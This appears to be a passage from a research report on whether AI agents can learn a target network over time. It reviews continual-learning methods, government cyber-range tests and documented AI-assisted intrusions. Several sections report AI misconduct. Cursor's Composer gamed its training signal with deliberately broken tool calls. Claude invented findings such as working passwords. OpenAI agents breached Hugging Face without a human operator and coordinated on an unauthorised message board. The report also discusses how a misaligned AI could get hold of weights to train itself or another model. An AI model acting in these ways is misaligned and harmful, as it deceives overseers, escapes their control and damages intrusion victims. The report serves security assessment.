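The newest results come from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with rules no model could know from training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and has to learn the rules from what happens. They measure improvement by comparing the agent's last few scores with its first few, on a scale where the best agents average about 60 points.

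They also compared ways of carrying experience from one game to the next. With Kimi K3, keeping the complete record of earlier games in context improved performance by 16.9 points. Writing down lessons after each game improved it by 14.8 points, and the other methods of condensing experience improved it by 1.8 to 8.3 points. Without any memory, the improvement was 0.3 points.

Condensing a record can introduce errors. In a game where the player combines ingredients to make gems, one system responded to a single failed combination by adding a rule to its own instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The raw record would have shown only that one attempt had failed, and a later copy of the model could have drawn its own conclusion.

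With Claude Opus 5, however, the complete record led to an improvement of 11.4 points, no better than the 11.6 and 12.3 points from two methods that condensed experience into written lessons. A stronger model may write better lessons, or the result may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues ran each series of five or ten attempts only three times per system. Keeping the raw records is still a sensible default, but it may not always work best.

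Flexible harnesses helped more than any of these methods. Claude Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points in OpenCode, an open-source programming harness, and by 27.1 points in Claude Code. These harnesses let the model decide when to look back at earlier games, do a calculation or check a plan, whereas the other methods follow preset steps. An agent in a network could similarly open its saved logs whenever something looks odd.

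Li and colleagues also had between 21 and 30 college students play each game. The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, slightly above the 81.8 of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the agent had a higher average score over all its attempts, 62.3 against the best students' 53.5, and improved more, by 27.1 points against 21.6. The comparison favours the students, because Li and colleagues chose the best student separately for each game. Over five or ten attempts, an agent with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar set of rules about as well as a very good human player.

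The students were more willing to try something new. After their score dropped, they set a personal best in their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had partly worked. Some agents learned a rule but didn't plan around it. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 had learned which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it filled the safe rooms too early and had nowhere to put a later guest. It corrected this in the next game.

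In half of the games, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout each time but kept the rules the same, and they compared this with repeating an identical game. Claude Opus 5 improved nearly as fast when the details changed, by 3.5 points per game compared with 4.1. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points per game to 2.2. The systems that coped badly sometimes picked the same menu position after the menu had changed, because they remembered what had worked but not why. An agent that notes "the payroll is on the third server in the list" could make the same mistake when the firm adds a server.

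## Learning by changing the model's weights

All the agents in those tests had fixed weights, so everything they learned was in their context windows or their files. The alternative is to keep training the model while it works, so that what it learns about the target changes its weights. Researchers have made progress on this since 2025, although the main published experiments use small models and teach them encyclopaedia articles or exam subjects, not company networks.

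### Two senses of continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* covers the broad and narrow senses of continual learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness saves outside them, such as notes and skills, and e is the agent's latest experience. U is the procedure that uses e to change θ or s. Continual learning in the broad sense includes useful changes to either θ or s, while the narrow sense includes only those to θ.

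A long intrusion requires continual learning in the broad sense, because the history won't fit in a context window, but agents can already meet that requirement with a folder of notes. It requires continual learning in the narrow sense if notes leave out something about the target that only training could supply. People who disagree about whether agents need continual learning may be using the term differently.

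### Training a model on one organisation

To teach a model the network of the company with 2,000 staff, a security firm would have to turn the agent's logs and the company's documents into training examples, choose a signal that shows whether the model is improving, decide which weights to change, and check afterwards that the model can still do everything else.

The simplest approach is to train on the documents as they are. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the model gave "live" a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave it 50%, the loss is 0.7. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

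new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Training on the raw text works badly for learning facts from a small collection of documents. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on single passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Its accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The firm would do better to train on questions and answers, summaries and conclusions drawn from the documents, so that the training data contains each fact in several forms.

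The firm could change all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or leave them alone and train a small addition. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights form large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the addition contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The firm could keep one addition per client and remove it after the job, but while it is in place it alters the model's calculations on every task, so it counts as a change to the weights.

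The final check is for catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. A model that learned the company's server names but became worse at programming would probably be a worse agent overall.

### Getting the model to write its own lessons

Zweiger and colleagues' method, SEAL, trains a model to write its own training examples. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list with LoRA, then tests each copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The lists that help most become examples for training the model to write better ones.

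The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

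SEAL did slightly better than training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But the model trained with SEAL got more than half of the questions wrong, even though the passages were simple enough for it to interpret correctly when they were in its context window. At that error rate, an agent would do better to look up information about a company's servers than to rely on its weights.

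SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on, and company wikis don't come with those. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write the questions itself while the passage is in its context. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 or so trials in their two rounds of training would take four to six hours if run in sequence. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

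### Self-distillation

A newer method has produced the strongest results on learning facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model in two roles. The teacher has an article in its context window, and the student has only a question about it. The student writes an answer, and at every token the training compares the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token. It then changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The measure of the difference is called the KL divergence:

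sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible tokens

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher, with the server list in its context, assigns 90% to "live" and 10% to "test", while the student assigns 50% to each. The divergence is 0.37, and it would fall to zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. In effect, the method stores in the weights what the model could already work out from the text.

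Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training. Some questions were directly about the articles. Others depended on them indirectly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
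| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

Lampinen and colleagues found that models sometimes couldn't use facts learned through fine-tuning when asked about them from another direction. The 98% on indirect questions suggests that better training can largely solve this problem. But the untrained model did slightly better when it had the right article, so the result doesn't show that weights are a better place for facts than files. Shenfeld and colleagues always gave it that article, though, while an agent's search might miss the one it needed, so training could still help where retrieval fails. The company's wiki is about 20 times as long as this set of articles, and the method might work less well at that size.

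Self-distillation also caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the student learns from its own answers and has to change less. When Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it quickly lost the earlier skills. Self-distillation still caused some loss of general ability, and it took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

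Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from context. On the science questions, it scored below ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points above it with 7 billion and seven points above it with 14 billion. Leading models are much larger and learn better from context, so their developers may be able to achieve more than these results suggest. Longer reasoning may be harder to preserve. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes failures when reasoning models use a related method to improve at mathematics. But Shenfeld and colleagues raised a small reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

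### Changing only a few weights

Forgetting might also be less of a problem if each update changed only weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model of 1.3 billion weights with a pool of a million memory slots in one of its middle layers. For each token, the model reads only a small number of slots. Before an update, a program scores every slot:

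share of reads for the new text × log((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1))

The sample of ordinary text has N batches, here 1,000, and the model read the slot in n of them. If it read a slot in all 1,000, the logarithm is 0, so the slot scores 0 however heavily the model uses it for the new text. If it read the slot in nine, the logarithm is 4.6. To learn a single fact, the update changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

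Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using many rewordings of each fact for its update. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on other questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory, and it learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory. With full fine-tuning and LoRA, the model learned much better from longer documents, which provided more varied text, but it still forgot more than with sparse memory.

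Developers would normally have to build these slots into a model before its original training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and also reports minimal forgetting. But sparse updates can limit learning. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a model with half a billion weights. The model's score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests of earlier abilities stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains but more forgetting.

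### Training while reading

Test-time training updates the weights as the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models that could attend only to the last 8,000 tokens but used the loss from predicting the next token to update some of their weights after every 1,000 tokens. Only the last quarter of the layers changed, and those layers also had a fixed part to protect earlier knowledge. The models' original training included these updates, so that the starting weights would be easy to improve in a few steps.

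With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the resulting model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model that could attend to the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast.

The test-time training model was very bad at remembering exact details, though. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model found it 99% of the time and theirs 6%. A model with the same 8,000-token window but no weight updates found it 7% of the time. The window covers about 6% of the text, so the test-time training model probably found the passkey only when it was still in the window, and the weight updates seem to have stored almost nothing of it.

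Tandon and colleagues compare this to how a person can forget a lecturer's words but still benefit from the lecture. An agent that learned about a company this way might get a good sense of how the staff write and what a normal request looks like, which is hard to put into notes. It would still need to keep the server names in files.

*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also has the model pick out relevant passages before training on them, and finds that choosing the right ones is a key part of the method's success. This works when the question is already known. Otherwise, an agent would have to choose what to train on without knowing what it will need, as it does when it writes notes. For this to count as continual learning, the agent would also have to keep the updated weights after it finishes with the document.

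### Cartridges

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced the key and value vectors that a model stores for a document with a much smaller set, trained so that the model would respond as if it had the whole document in context. A Cartridge is produced by training, like a weight update, but the model's weights stay fixed. An agent could load a Cartridge for one company and remove it when it moved on, as it could with a file of notes. However, a person can't read a Cartridge or correct one line of it.

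In the exam's formula, a Cartridge is part of s, not θ, so it counts as continual learning only in the broad sense, even though making one requires training. Showing that notes are not enough does not by itself establish that the model's weights have to change.

To make a Cartridge, the model first writes and answers questions about short sections of the document, such as requests for summaries or uses of the information. Training then brings the model's answers with the Cartridge close to its answers with the section in context, much as in self-distillation. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on the raw text instead, the Cartridge memorised the document almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions.

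With the quiz, Cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One Cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material, for a model with a 128,000-token context window. The model translated better with the Cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context.

A Cartridge for a model of 8 billion weights took about half an hour to train on eight high-end processors. If each Cartridge covered 200,000 tokens, the company's 4-million-token wiki would need 20 Cartridges and about ten hours of training. At the same compression, the 20 Cartridges would use about as much memory as 104,000 tokens of ordinary text. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined only two Cartridges at a time, so it isn't clear whether 20 would work together. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the training to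 large collections of documents.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored documents with LoRA for comparison. As they increased the size of the LoRA addition, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7 to 45.3, while with Cartridges it fell only to 54.3. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how Cartridges affect unrelated questions more thoroughly and found a larger problem. Cartridges disturbed the answers more than having the full document in context did, and the model sometimes claimed an answer came from the document when it didn't.

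They reduced the damage in two ways without losing the benefit for questions about the document. They mixed some general questions into the training, and they added a router, a small program that removes the Cartridge when a question seems unrelated to it. An agent's tasks often mix local facts with general skill, so a router might remove the Cartridge when it is relevant, much as a search can fail to return the right note.

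### Frequent retraining in a commercial product

At least one company already updates a product's model weights based on how people use it. Cursor, which makes programming software, uses people's interactions with its Composer agent as a training signal and produces a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Composer 1.5 improved modestly. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

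Composer also learned to game the signal. It sometimes made deliberately broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, or asked unnecessary questions to put off an edit. Similarly, an agent training itself inside a network might learn to do nothing if, for example, it were penalised for triggering alerts.

Composer's retraining is continual learning in the narrow sense, but it improves one model for all users rather than adapting a separate model to each customer's code. It also uses billions of tokens of interactions. An agent that read a million tokens a day in one network would need almost three years to collect one billion.

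### Learning from a single target

Rewording observations of one target can produce more training text but not more evidence. If an agent has seen the night-shift administrator approve a request twice, 64 rewordings of that observation still describe two approvals. If the agent misunderstood them, training would repeat the mistake 64 times.

An intruder also gets little feedback. Cursor's users react to an edit within minutes, and the SEAL experiments had answers to check against. An intruder may get no reaction until defenders shut off its access after four months, and then it would have to work out which of several thousand actions gave it away. An authorised tester is better off because the company can tell it what the defenders noticed.

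Self-distillation doesn't need a score, but the student can learn only what the teacher can infer from the text in its context. If the company's documents never show what makes a request look odd to its staff, the teacher won't be able to infer it. This training could make written knowledge easier to use, but it wouldn't recover tacit knowledge that left no trace in the text.

Forgetting becomes more serious over a long stay. An agent that updated its weights every day would make 122 updates in an espionage case of median length. If each update erased 0.5% of what remained of some earlier ability, about 54% of that ability would be left at the end. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes older material into each new round of training. Lin and colleagues point out that replay takes more training as experience accumulates, because there is more old material to include.

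Dorovatas and colleagues propose storing new facts outside the model and updating its weights only occasionally, to absorb general patterns from those facts. This seems the most sensible division for learning a single target network. The agent would keep exact names and exceptions in files, where it can check them, and training would teach it the habits and styles that are hard to write down. But they present this as a plan for future research, and how to combine the two kinds of memory reliably is still an open problem. None of the experiments above shows that such an agent would know a network better than one with good notes.

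### Who can update the weights

Developers can retrain their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and retrain it. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The experiments with small models needed relatively little hardware, but Kimi K2.5 is far larger and would need much more.

An ordinary customer of a closed model mostly can't use these methods, because the customer only exchanges text with the model and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some providers will fine-tune certain models on a customer's data, but the provider runs the training and can refuse. A criminal group would also have to give the provider its stolen documents. Cartridges have the same problem, because making and loading them requires access to the model's internal vectors.

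Attackers who want to update a model's weights would therefore usually have to use an open model. If the best closed model were more capable, training would have to improve the open model by more than the gap between them to be worthwhile.

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, faces similar limits. When it works as an agent through an ordinary harness, it has no more access to its weights than a customer does. To train itself on a target, it would need a copy of those weights, computing power, and a way to run the new version. It might get these if its developer used it to manage training runs, or if it had already copied itself to machines the developer didn't control.

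Such a system could also train a different model. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, implications written by GPT-4.1 helped to train the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Similarly, an agent with fixed weights could in principle write training material about a company for a small open model, then ask that model questions about the company. The agent wouldn't need access to its own weights, but the small model would have to answer much more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B did in the experiment.

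## What AI agents have shown in test networks and real intrusions

Most of the experiments described so far tested learning on databases, games or encyclopaedia articles. Evidence about networks comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attack and defence, and from public accounts of intrusions in which the attackers used agents. It shows clearly that agents can get through an unfamiliar network in hours, but is much weaker on whether they become familiar with one over time.

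### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run many models on a test network it named The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it. It can continue until it finishes or uses up a fixed budget of tokens.

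*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The table also includes results for a later version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, taken from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

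| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens raised the average number of steps it completed by about six. If each further tenfold increase had added another six, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to finish. Mythos Preview finished within 100 million, so a better model helped far more than a larger token budget. Each model presumably started with no knowledge of the network, so the improvement came from skill rather than familiarity.

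*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress* estimates that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours, while AISI's other accounts give 20. Both are less than three working days. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours. The last ten steps would take an expert about 8 hours, longer than the first 22.

The results don't show whether larger budgets help because the agent learns about the network as it goes or simply because it gets more attempts. The agents do seem to keep track of what they have found. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many older models stopped making progress early, partly because they lost track of their situation and couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models kept going, helped by compaction, which let them retain more of their history. They solved about 8% of AISI's shorter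 cyber tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

But an agent with a budget of 100 million tokens probably spends most of it rereading earlier text, so it takes in much less new information about its target. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or less than a dollar per million tokens, which suggests that most of the tokens were cheap rereading. If each step added 1,000 tokens and the agent reread everything each time, it would use up the budget after about 450 steps, with a history of only 450,000 tokens. That history would fit in the context window of most leading models, but the history of a 122-day intrusion would not.

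An attacker who chose an open model so that they could train it on a target would probably give up some capability. On the same range, GLM-5.2, the strongest open model that AISI had tested by mid-2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether weaker models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

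### A harder network, solved in an afternoon

As models improved, AISI built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

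Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The NCSC still responded to the result by telling organisations that they must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

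Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to work out how the network fitted together. They did so within one run, which is good evidence that they can learn a network's layout quickly. The range can't show much about the effect of accumulated familiarity, though, because an agent that already succeeds every time without prior knowledge of the network can't succeed more often. Such knowledge could only make it faster, cheaper to run or, if anyone were watching, less conspicuous.

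### What the ranges leave out

Of the four kinds of knowledge that human operators gather, The Last Ones mainly tests naming and layout, and has little of either. At 100 tokens per machine, an inventory would take about 2,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for the firm of 2,000 staff. AISI describes its ranges as machines, services and flaws arranged into a chain of attacks, and doesn't mention simulated staff. In a network without staff, an agent has no administrators' hours to learn, no clerk's payments to watch and no month-end to wait for.

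AISI also points out that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. They can try everything they think of, so knowing where to look only saves them time.

The tests are also short, and none requires an agent to remember what happened a week earlier. The longest task in AISI's separate set of narrower cyber tasks would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls as tasks get longer.

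These results also don't measure how much an agent gains from records of earlier work on the same network. Measuring that would require matched runs with and without the records. At $85 a run, ten runs of each kind would cost $1,700. The main expense would be building a simulated company with several weeks' worth of things to learn.

### Ranges with defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks in which AI agents can defend as well as attack. Without defenders, the attacking agents had success rates of 41% to 100%. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker had captured none of its 15 machines after 48 minutes. In a company network of about 20 machines, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines it captured by 45%.

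Success on an undefended range is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do against an alert defender. An attacker facing a defender can also learn how that defender responds, but it has little chance to do so if it loses within an hour. The defender here is also an AI agent rather than a security team with shifts, holidays and unread logs.

In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, agents completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied widely between runs. They had trouble with long sequences of actions after getting in and left warning signs when defenders were active. Starting from scratch each time probably adds to the variation, since one lucky early guess can decide how the rest of a run goes.

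A full intrusion can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Irregular is a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, and SOLVE+ is its method for rating how difficult a simulated operation is. It scores several abilities separately, including gathering information and staying hidden. For each step of the operation, it combines the scores like this:

step score = ln(sum of e^c over the abilities − (n − 1))

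Here c is the score for one ability and n is the number of abilities, five. The hardest ability dominates the result, so two abilities that each score 3.0 combine to about 3.7, not 6. A sixth score, for planning and coordinating the whole operation, can add at most two points to a total that usually falls between 0 and 10. Irregular's worked example uses methods of APT29, a Russian espionage group known for long campaigns. Planning adds only 0.84 points to its total of 5.4, and staying hidden hardly affects the two hardest steps.

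This covers more of a real operation than counting completed steps does. But evaluators assign the scores before any agent attempts the scenario, and the scores describe how hard the scenario is for people. They can't show whether it would be easier for an agent that had already spent a month in the network.

AISI has also tried models on a test copy of its own research platform, a system that people actually use. Over two weeks, staff had several models look for configuration mistakes in the copy, and they found and fixed real problems. The staff already knew the platform, so the knowledge of it may have come from them rather than from the models.

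### Progress left behind in the target

An agent can also benefit from earlier work without notes. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a set of security challenges. People using chatbots from 2025 had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours to try. Claude Code, running two models from early 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

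During these tests, one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. The models didn't need a shared memory because that progress remained on the target, which the first model had left partly broken into.

The second model inherited mostly access rather than familiarity with the network. It could use the opening without knowing how the first model had found it, and it would lose the benefit once the owner closed the opening. If testers measure gain on a range without restoring the network to its original state between runs, the second agent may appear to have learned something when it has only used access left over from the first run.

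Sperisen and colleagues think simple challenges and undefended ranges may soon be too easy to be informative, and call for tests with active defenders.

### Several days of written records

Real intrusions have the staff and business activity that test networks lack, but investigators see only part of what the attackers knew. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the operators had built their own harness around a commercial programming agent. The harness kept the operation's context across sessions spanning several days, and the written records allowed the operators to resume an interrupted intrusion or hand it to someone else.

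This is some evidence that knowledge about a target accumulated. The harness kept that knowledge in files that both people and agents could use. But nobody compared later actions with those of an agent without the files, so the case doesn't show how much the files helped.

The records also weren't fully reliable, because Claude sometimes invented findings. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A human operator might misremember a password, but would be less likely to record a success that never happened. The people running the campaign had to check Claude's results, which limited how much they could leave to it.

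### Breaches completed in hours

Later cases are better evidence of fast reading. Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person used several AI agents against one company. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the intrusion took less than 10 hours, while teams of human specialists would normally have needed about two weeks for the same work. The agents mapped the company's internal systems, searched its code for passwords and took over important administrator accounts. They passed information between agents and sessions in structured text files.

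The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security weaknesses and left it for the victim. At 500 words a page, the audit would be 40,000 words, or roughly 50,000 to 67,000 tokens, so an agent could read all of it and still have more than 90% of a million-token context window free. The agents assembled this written knowledge of the target within a day.

The audit covers what agents can find out by reading and testing systems. Unit 42 does not report that the agents learned when administrators worked or which requests staff would find odd, and a ransomware attack completed in 10 hours hardly requires such knowledge. A person also set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. An outside analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) says a human directed the intrusion and delegated tactical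 work to AI.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes similarly fast breaches. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. In another case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often did not understand the networks they broke into and left the details to the agent. Any knowledge of the network was therefore the agent's, and it was of little use to either of them after the data was stolen.

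Another criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, or about three hours each if it attacked them one at a time. It had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small adjustments for each target. The group kept a separate file for every target, but it carried over only its skill from one company to the next.

### Long campaigns against many victims

Some campaigns in Anthropic's report lasted much longer, but a campaign's length doesn't show how long the attacker stayed in any one network. One French-speaking activist used agents for a month against 42 targets among European political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. Divided evenly, a month leaves about two days for each break-in.

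A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group behind Irregular's worked example, used AI at every stage. Scheduled jobs kept some of its stolen access working and kept collecting victims' files without human involvement. These jobs could run for months without the intruders learning anything new about how a victim worked. The operators also spent several days studying material stolen from a drone project, and learned about its suppliers and an unannounced product. That knowledge only counts as familiarity if it later helped them act in that target's network, and Anthropic doesn't report that it did.

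The clearest case of lasting memory is an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, at least two of them university students. Their harness saved information between sessions so that an agent could resume in the middle of a campaign. Anthropic says the harness saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions.

Most of that isn't familiarity with a target network, since credentials provide access and standing instructions apply to any victim. The state of an operation might include knowledge of a network, such as which servers the agent had already searched, but Anthropic doesn't describe the entries in enough detail to tell. The group also targeted about fifty organisations. Its automated reconnaissance stored each round's findings in a persistent memory and used them to add targets for the next round, so the memory seems to have helped the group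 reach more targets rather than learn more about any one of them.

In all of these operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to use what they had stolen. An operator who reads an agent's reports for a month may become familiar with a victim even if the agent starts every session with only its files. Anthropic's account shows that the harness kept information, but not how much the operators remembered or how often they corrected the agent.

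Anthropic selected the most notable cases, and none involved its strongest models except one unrelated case. Anthropic can also observe only what attackers do with Claude, so an operator who used Claude to break in and then worked by hand for two months would appear in its records as a short intrusion.

### Agents without a human operator

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents ran the whole attack without a human operator and reached several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agents were OpenAI's own, and they coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

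Hugging Face's investigators found that the agents had worked from many short-lived computing environments. Anything an agent learned in one had to be stored elsewhere to be useful later. The agents kept this knowledge themselves, and a shared message board could store it without a person to maintain it.

That makes it the closest public case to an agent becoming familiar with a target network on its own. But a few days of very rapid activity aren't enough to tell whether the agents used what they had learned earlier or just read quickly. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events, but the company doesn't say whether the agents acted more efficiently towards the end. Comparing early and late actions in the log, such as the number of failed attempts before each success, would help show whether they did.

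The agents may have exchanged messages for longer than the intrusion lasted. An unverified reader comment under Schneier's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the exchange from 26 May to 4 July, about 40 days. Even if those dates are right, the agents weren't necessarily inside the target for all that time.

### Whether the agents stayed unnoticed

A patient intruder uses familiarity with a network partly to avoid attention, and the evidence that agents can do this is weak. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the NCSC's judgement from March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) still found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that autonomous agents left distinctive traces in the intrusions Unit 42 had tracked. Hugging Face detected its intruders with AI-assisted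 monitoring that connected separate warning signs.

These observations come from attacks that somebody noticed, so they would probably look much the same if other agents were staying hidden. Many of the attackers also had little reason to be quiet. A criminal who plans to send a ransom note the same evening doesn't need to limit activity to the administrators' working hours, and AISI's ranges don't reward an agent for doing so.

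### Weeks inside one network

No public case shows an AI agent, without a human operator, building up knowledge of one target over weeks and then using it. The closest case with human operators is the campaign reported in November 2025, which had several days of saved context, and the closest without them is the Hugging Face intrusion.

This is only weak evidence that agents can't do it. Most of the attackers wanted something they could take within hours, so they never tried to stay. Developers also ban the accounts of attackers they detect, which can end a campaign early. An attacker running an open model on private computers couldn't be banned this way, but would also be less likely to appear in a developer's report.

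Intrusions also take time to discover. The models that solved Zero Energy are only a few months old. If a spy had used one of them to enter a network on 1 September 2026 and stayed hidden for 122 days, the median for espionage, the victim would not discover the intrusion until 1 January 2027.

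## Knowledge that is out of date or false

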